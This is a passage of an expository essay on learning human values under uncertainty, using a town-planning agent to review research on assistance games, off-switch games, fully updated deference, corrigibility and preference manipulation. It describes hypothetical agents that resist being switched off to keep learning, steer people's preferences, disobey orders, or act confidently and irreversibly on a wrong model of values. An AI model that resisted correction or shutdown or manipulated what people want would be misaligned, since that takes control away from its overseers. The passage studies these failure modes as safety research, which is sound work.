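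Suppose the town's agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and chooses to build the park rather than housing. If it then applied the noisy-choice formula to its own choice with a rationality parameter of 2, as it does to Ruth's votes, the probability of A would rise to 0.92. A second decision of the same kind would raise it to 0.99. The agent could have predicted both increases before it acted, so updating this way would violate conservation of expected evidence.

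To prevent this, the agent should condition on its actions without treating them as evidence. It should update on how probable each observation would be under each candidate, given what it did, and never on how probable its own action would be. In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the probability of a history given an environment counts only the probabilities of the observations and takes the actions as fixed. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a fridge, where seeing milk inside is evidence that there is milk but deciding to look is not.

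The rule is justified because the agent's probabilities caused its choice. With A at 0.6, it would have built the park whichever candidate was right, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Ruth's votes are different because we assume that her values cause them. Quetzal_rainbow had in mind a disorganised superintelligence working out what it already values, and such a system might be more like Ruth. Its actions could be evidence about its values if they came from impulses it doesn't understand, but not if it chose them by calculating with its current probabilities.

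In practice, an agent could also steer its evidence in a subtler way. If it learns from traces of past choices, such as the well-kept drainage ditch, it may forget that it built the housing on the plot and take the housing as a sign that residents wanted homes. It therefore needs a record of its own actions and their indirect effects, such as the shops that opened to serve the new houses.

### When contact with the agent changes people's values

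The cases so far have assumed a fixed fact that the agent could distort or discover. But people's values also change, and an agent that advises a town for twenty years will help change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by letting a person's reward function change along with the rest of the world. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he became a believer. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100. A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment, as he feels it then, will make him a believer if it plans at least three steps ahead.

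Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves only his original wishes would push him into it and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which values count:

| Values that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those people have at each moment | Making people easier to please pays off |
| Those they end up with | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
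| Those they start with | They can't change their minds, and Derek stays miserable |
| Those they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on that, and Derek's problem remains |
| Those of each moment, with all influence on values forbidden | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Those of the present moment, with no planning ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
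| One set chosen by the designer | She has to know which set is right |
| Every set they could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

They also point out that we can judge two cases differently even when the mathematics is the same. Suppose Bob dislikes piano practice but would love it after a hard first month. The numbers could be identical to those in the conspiracy theory example, yet many people would be glad that somebody had pushed him. The designer therefore has to add an assumption about which influences are legitimate, as she did about how people choose.

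Before the agent asks whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate, it has to work out whether they changed at all. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions within two weeks, with 60 choices per session and six cases repeated throughout. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case involved difficult trade-offs. Models fitted to separate sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Individually trained models made errors about 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects.

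Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Suppose Ruth favours nature over homes in two early sessions and homes over nature in two later ones. Her early answers deserve more trust if she got tired, and her later ones do if she worked out what mattered to her. If her answers are noisy, all four should count equally. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. Their study lasted only days and used imaginary patients, so it can't show how much values change over years of contact with an adviser.

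Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape what people want and propose five limits on how they do it:

- **Inner coherence.** The system shouldn't set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should approve of the course of events when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as a human tutor for a student.
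- **Epistemic integrity.** The factual errors behind her preferences shouldn't grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

None of these limits is enough alone. Successful brainwashing passes the test of endorsement, and a cap on influence restricts a sound argument as much as a lie of equal effect. Combining the limits is more useful, since the rule about factual errors catches many of the lies. But they still don't determine which changes are improvements, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that deciding that takes a further normative commitment.

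For a prior over utility functions, part of the answer is a likelihood that accounts for what the agent chose to show. Suppose the target is what Ruth would want if she were well informed, and the agent shows her both the meadow and the overcrowded flats. Suppose she would then favour homes with probability 0.7 if B fits the target and 0.3 if A does. Her change of mind raises B from 0.5 to 0.7. If the agent shows her only the flats, she might favour homes with probability 0.9 either way. Her change of mind would then leave B at 0.5 and be no better as evidence than the hired lawyer's case for housing, even though everything she saw was real.

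Rejecting every change that the agent could predict would be simpler but too strict. If the agent knows that no rare orchid grows on the plot, it can predict that telling Ruth will make her less keen on the park, but she still learns something. A better test is whether the agent would have told her an equally relevant fact that favoured the park. The designer can partly enforce this by letting someone other than the agent choose what residents hear, or by requiring the agent to present the best case for each plan.

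Some changes in what people want involve no new information. If the agent builds housing and Ruth grows fond of her new neighbours, her fondness is a good reason not to demolish the houses but poor evidence that they were the right choice, because she might have grown just as fond of a park. The designer can keep the two apart by specifying the date of the values that count for each decision. The decision about the plot is then judged by what residents wanted, or would have wanted if informed, before the agent made it. Later decisions can use later values.

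That works for one plot but is harder to apply over a lifetime. A child who grows up with the agent as her teacher has no earlier adult values to consult, and she may have little in common with the person she would have become without it. Gathering more evidence won't settle which of these two people the agent should serve. The designer has to decide, preferably together with the parents and others who will live with the result.

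## Testing a prior before relying on it

Once the designer has chosen the pool, the scales, the starting probabilities and the likelihoods, she can test how they work together before the agent builds anything. To do so, she needs to know what a good prior should do. In *how to model uncertainty about preferences*, quetzal_rainbow asks for four properties, besides a solution to the puzzle about an agent's own choices:

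- **Controllable updates.** Only a specified class of events, such as human feedback, should count as evidence about values.
- **Preservation of value.** Suppose an agent is 60 percent sure that it values paperclips and 40 percent sure that it values human flourishing, and expects to learn no more. It should save at least part of the universe for flourishing.
- **Convergence.** In the best case, learning should lead to firm conclusions.
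- **An alarm.** An agent that suspects that no candidate fits the evidence should shut down and send its operators an error log.

Some of these conflict with each other or with the rest of the design. For example, plain averaging can fail to preserve one of the candidates' values. Suppose the town has 100 hectares to allocate, each hectare of park adds the same amount under candidate A (nature), each hectare of housing adds the same amount under candidate B (homes), and B has a probability of 0.6. Every hectare is then worth 0.6 as housing and 0.4 as park, so the agent builds housing on all 100. If the value of each use instead grows with the square root of its area, the agent gives 69 hectares to homes and 31 to nature. Quetzal_rainbow suggests Nash bargaining, which would split the land 60 to 40 even without diminishing returns but violates the independence condition.

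Controllable updates conflict with convergence. If only surveys count as evidence and no survey mentions water, the agent never learns that residents fear floods. The agent may also be able to predict a survey's result from the housing waiting list, but under its rules it cannot change its probabilities until the survey arrives. Armstrong's agent was in this position when it predicted that its programmer would answer "cake" and avoided asking.

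Convergence makes the agent harder to correct, because a nearly certain agent needs a lot of contrary feedback before it changes its plan. The alarm is also less likely to go off when a wrong candidate predicts the evidence well. Whether this resistance to correction does harm depends on what the agent converges to.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

At even odds between A and B, the mixed site is the best plan and is worth 0.65. If people could tell the agent for certain which candidate was right, it could build something worth 1, so their answer is worth 0.35. The answer is worth less as the agent becomes more confident:

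| Probability of B | Best plan now | Value of that plan | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mixed site | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.88 | Housing | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | Housing | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the delay from asking lowers utility by 0.05, the agent asks in the first two cases but not in the last. That is sensible if A or B is right. But suppose candidate C (flood safety) is right and the designer left it out. Families whose streets flood apply for new homes, and the agent considers each application three times as likely under B as under A. After four applications, B has a probability of 0.99, and the agent confidently builds housing on the flood plain, which is worth 0 under C.

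People might hope to stop the agent at this point, based on research on assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes these as games in which a human knows the reward function, a robot doesn't, and the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues used such a game to study an off switch. They found that a robot unsure of its objective has a reason to leave the switch working, because a person who uses it gives the robot evidence that its plan was bad.

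Suppose B has a probability of 0.88 and leaving the plot empty is worth 0.4 under both A and B. Building housing immediately is worth 0.88. If the agent announces the plan first, and residents stop it exactly when A is right, the result is worth 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.93, so the agent should announce first. But if residents make the wrong decision one time in ten, announcing first is worth only 0.87, and building immediately is better. At that error rate, the agent stops deferring to residents once the probability of B exceeds 6/7.

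*The Veto Variable* (2026) states that the result holds only if the agent has calibrated uncertainty about its objective and people's interventions are rational enough to be informative. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) notes that a powerful AI may have private information, which the original game didn't allow for. An agent that has read a soil report residents haven't seen may expect them to stop a good plan by mistake.

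Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a more basic objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that the agent can instead refuse to be switched off, learn what it still needs to know from people, and then pursue the result itself. Suppose the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to be correct, and residents want to switch it off and decide for themselves. It expects them to choose correctly nine times in ten.

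| What the agent could do | Value by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Build the mixed site now | 0.65 |
| Let residents switch it off and choose between park and housing | 0.9 |
| Stay on until one candidate reaches 0.99, then build | 0.99 |

Being switched off is better than acting on today's beliefs, as the argument for deference says. But staying on is better still, so the agent has a reason to resist even while it is completely unsure whether A or B is right. It can't consider that residents may be stopping it because of floods, since it gives that explanation zero probability.

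The test for any prior is therefore to ask what it becomes after all the evidence the agent could obtain, because the agent will then act as if that were its fixed goal. The agent doesn't have to become certain. If no evidence can separate A from B, it keeps averaging them at even odds, and that average is a single utility function that no longer changes. For a pool with only A and B, the test might give these results:

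| What is right | Where the evidence leads | What the agent builds | What that is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature (A) | A | Park | 1 |
| Homes (B) | B | Housing | 1 |
| Both equally | A or B, by chance | Park or housing | 0.5 |
| Flood safety (C) | B | Housing | 0 |

People most need to be able to stop the agent in the last two cases, but it is just as confident there as in the first two. The designer also can't count on adding C later. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that the agent would oppose changes to its rule for learning values, just as an agent with a fixed goal would oppose changes to that goal. Because it assigns B a probability of 0.99, it expects any change that might lead to a park to make things worse.

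### Replies from defenders of uncertain objectives

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* also reports Russell's replies and Yudkowsky's answers to them. Russell objects that the agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better one a probability of zero. He says an agent that starts with a weak prior will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that even if the prior excludes the right function, maximising one that is 0.1 percent different should still give people at least 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone.

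That figure assumes that optimizing two slightly different functions produces outcomes of similar value. A pool that contains A and B but not C omits only one consideration, yet the agent's final plan is worth nothing.

Russell also denies that the agent would just stay on and keep learning. Staying on is itself an action that people might object to, for instance if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, the agent should ask about that too. Yudkowsky replies that the agent will stop investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, and that it can predict this and protect itself in advance.

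Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether a rule for learning values is easier to write than the values themselves. Russell compares the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, which nobody can do in their head, though anyone with a correct algorithm has made progress. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values, but says this doesn't help with the off switch. He argues that nobody needs to stop an agent whose rule is correct, and that an agent whose rule is wrong won't let anyone correct it.

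According to the same article, the main question is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. It could, because a narrow pool of utility functions may omit the right one, and a very wide pool contains functions that no behaviour can distinguish. Yudkowsky therefore has the stronger argument about the off switch, although Russell is right that an agent that can learn is a large improvement on one with a handwritten goal. A defender could also accept that deference should end, since an agent that knew what residents wanted would rarely need their orders. But the designer would first need good evidence that the agent had learned what they wanted.

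*The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts that assistance games are an improvement, but objects that the agent is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not about whether they have one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game and argues for allowing both gaps in preferences, as with Ruth's set of utility functions, and utilities on which some things matter infinitely more than others. These infinite differences would bring back the problem of infinite stakes for an agent that averages.

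### The missing rule from people to values

To pass the test, a prior and its likelihoods must let us infer what people value from observations of them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, claimed that nobody had proposed a satisfactory rule for doing this, even in principle. His claim also covered the easier problem of identifying one limited task, such as using molecular nanotechnology to make a single strawberry and then stopping, with few side effects.

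One reason is that a rule has to rely on some signal from people, and people can get that signal wrong or the agent may be able to manipulate it. Having the agent learn the rule doesn't solve this, because someone still has to say when it has learned the right one. A rule such as "something good just happened if the humans smiled" could work well in small trials and fail once the agent can control people's faces.

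Researchers have written down formal rules, but only for idealised settings. Oesterheld (2016), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, uses Bayesian inference to define the satisfaction of preferences in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules. He says the result is not immediately applicable. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* gives a complete procedure in computer code. The procedure searches for a decision algorithm that matches the causal processes in a person's brain and best compresses her behaviour, then works out what her concepts refer to in the world. Because it uses information about the brain as well as behaviour, the theorem about planners doesn't directly apply to it.

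However, the procedure assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. In a discussion of the proposal, its author adds that detailed emulations of whole brains would probably be enough, but a designer can't obtain those either. A precise definition can also still be wrong, since there is no independent list of anyone's true values to check it against.

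The claim still holds in 2026 for any rule that a designer could run. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose what a user might want and score how well each proposal fits the conversation, partly because a trustworthy prior or a robust estimate of the likelihood may not be available. This is useful for interpreting requests, but the scores come from the language model's judgement, and nobody has shown that they lead to the right values given unlimited evidence. Better prediction won't be enough either, because the designer would still have to choose which answer counts when Ruth's answer depends on the order of her experiences.

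### Checks that a designer can run

The easiest check needs no data. The designer draws many utility functions from the prior and looks at which option each ranks highest. If every function has the form *w*A + (1 − *w*)B, with *w* spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 36 percent rank the park highest, 30 percent the mixed site and 33 percent housing. None ranks leaving the plot empty highest, because the mixed site is better under both A and B. A designer who knows that towns sometimes keep flood plains empty on purpose would see that the prior is missing something.

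She can then test whether the agent recovers values she already knows. She invents a resident who cares only about homes, simulates the resident's votes, and checks that the probability of B rises. If the simulation uses the same likelihood as the agent, the test finds programming errors and shows which candidates the evidence can't separate. It doesn't show what happens when real people behave differently, so she should also simulate people who break the agent's assumptions.

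*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a test of this kind, in which a simulated person and a robot cooked together and only the person knew the recipe. Some simulated people chose their actions partly to show the robot what they wanted, while others acted without considering the robot. The table shows how often the pair made the right dish:

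| Simulated person | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy non-teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 75% |
| Rational non-teacher | 74% | 67% |
| Noisy non-teacher | 36% | 48% |

The person's behaviour mattered more than the robot's assumptions about it. When the person was noisy and didn't teach, the pair made the wrong dish about half the time even if the robot's model of her was correct. A designer who tests only with cooperative simulated residents will therefore be too optimistic.

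She can run a recovery test on the pool by deleting one candidate at a time, simulating people for whom that candidate is right, and seeing what the agent builds. If she deletes A, the agent still builds the park, because C recommends it too. If she deletes B, the agent builds the park when it should build housing. The test shows how much the agent depends on each candidate she has thought of, but it can't reveal candidates missing from her list.

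She should also check how the result depends on the pool, the scales and the likelihoods. Suppose Ruth votes once for housing over the park. With every candidate on a scale of 0 to 1 and equally probable beforehand, the agent's plan depends on the pool and on the rationality parameter, β:

| | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Housing | Mixed site |
| A, B and C | Housing | Park |

If B's scale is three times as large, the agent builds housing in all four cases. A designer who starts with A and B, a β of 2 and equal scales, and changes one setting at a time, would never see the agent choose the park. That happens only when she both adds C and lowers β, so she needs to try combinations. The agent builds housing in six of the eight combinations, but that doesn't give housing a probability of 6/8, because the designer chose which settings to try.

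*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies mathematically which errors reward inference can tolerate, both in the model of behaviour and in the model of the environment. For the town, that means also varying what the agent assumes about the site, such as whether housing there would stay dry.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

Once the agent is running, it can check whether any candidate utility function explains what people do. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) shows what can happen without this check. A person pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from her, but the robot's candidate objectives don't include distance from people. The push also moves the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table.

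In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates β together with the person's values. If her behaviour looks close to random under every candidate utility function, the estimate of β falls, and the robot learns less from what she does.

In the town, suppose β is either 2 or 0, and five of ten votes favour housing. Those votes are about 77 times as probable with a β of 0 as with a β of 2, so the agent should conclude that neither A nor B explains them. But suppose C is right, and eight of the ten voters favour housing because they hope to move out of streets that flood. Those votes are about 2.6 times as probable with a β of 2, so the agent takes them as slightly noisy support for B. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to matter more with richer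 sets of candidates, which can explain almost any single action. They propose collecting more varied input, since a wrong candidate is less likely to explain all of it.

### Early experiments on obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies how misspecified learners respond to people's orders. It simulates a person who orders a robot to take one of ten actions and sometimes orders the wrong one. The robot infers her values from her orders and decides whether to obey. If its model is correct, a robot that maximises expected utility does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and if the person makes mistakes, it does better by sometimes disobeying.

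When the robot's list of features included irrelevant extras, it obeyed more often than it would have with a correct list, and still did better than a fully obedient robot. When the list was missing features, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. This is a good reason to include too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also found advantages in ignoring the prior. A robot that adopts whichever values make the person's orders most probable is at least as likely to obey her first order as any other robot that learns values from orders. It also takes the same actions if its rationality parameter is wrong, because the error only rescales its estimate of her values. If a robot uses a prior, a wrong parameter can change its actions, because the parameter determines how quickly orders outweigh the prior. But a robot without a prior can't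 use what the designer knew beforehand.

They used this result to test for wrong features. A robot that ignores the prior should nearly always agree with a person's first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that its features are wrong. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders while it checked, and kept obeying if it found too many disagreements. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. In the town, an order to leave the plot empty would suggest that the features are wrong, since no mixture of A and B makes that the best plan.

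*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a robot's reason to obey. In one of its games, a safe action earns 1, and a risky action earns either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10 percent of games, the robot has a sign error in its reward function and believes the risky action earns either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5 percent of games and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no game can earn more than 2, the average cannot be positive, however the person gives orders.

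An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty robot is sure that being switched off would be a mistake. If the programmers instead force it to shut down when ordered, the person can order the safe action and then switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the average becomes negative again if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down leads to other failures. If the reward is large, working robots shut down too. If it equals what the robot expects to lose, the robot will avoid the switch for even a trivial gain.

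Carey also found a weakness in the alarm proposed by Milli and colleagues. Suppose the agent treats houses on raised foundations and houses at ground level as the same action, and residents always order raised ones. The agent correctly predicts "houses" every time, so it doesn't set off the alarm, even though it then builds them at ground level.

He concluded that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough to verify and should work even when the prior is wrong. Later work also separates obedience from learning values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee that an agent accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for changing a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates to it, and proves that, under a stated condition, this doesn't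 reduce performance. A designer who could build such an agent could replace a prior that turned out to be wrong, but she would still need a good prior for the agent to be useful.

### Assistance games since 2025

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which house they wanted. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The assistant learned to predict the goal from the person's actions and used those predictions to plan.

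When working with a simulated person, the new assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the number of actions the person needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 percent. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. The players were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. For example, when a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

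The researchers also compared eight models of how people build. A model that approximated noisy choice finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. It also predicted people's individual actions poorly. Models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players matched people's speed much better and generally produced the best assistants. These results give designers a reason to check the noisy-choice formula against real behaviour before using it.

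*AssistanceZero* shows that an agent can act usefully under a prior over an enormous number of goals. It doesn't test what happens when the prior omits the right goal, because the goals are houses made of blocks on a grid, and the assistant can represent every possible arrangement. The researchers could also measure success exactly, since they had chosen the target house themselves.

An agent can resist correction even when the right goal is in its pool. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more. The person wants both remaining blocks at the side, but the robot thinks she probably wants one at the side and one on top. Placing a block at the side is her only good move if she wants the first shape, and one of two equally good moves if she wants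 the second. Her move is therefore twice as probable under the first goal, and raises that goal's probability from *b* to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. No move she could make would prevent this. Even if she puts her own block on top in protest, the robot puts its block at the side, which completes the same wrong shape.

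Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that she chooses her moves to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have placed her block on top, so placing it at the side now signals the first. In the ideal case where she is fully rational, the robot then identifies her goal correctly from any prior that gave it a nonzero probability. This works only if each goal has its own signal and signaling has no downside for her. She still can't signal a goal that isn't on the robot's list.

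Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a language-model assistant, REVOIR, that calculates whether a question is worth asking. It generates several interpretations of the user's request, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble to the user. On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Language models that reasoned without this calculation asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

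When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. That is reasonable for factual questions, but a town can't easily undo a housing estate built on a flood plain. An agent that makes decisions about land therefore needs to consider how hard a mistake would be to reverse when it decides whether to ask. But it will treat that difficulty as zero for any mistake that none of its candidate utility functions recognise.
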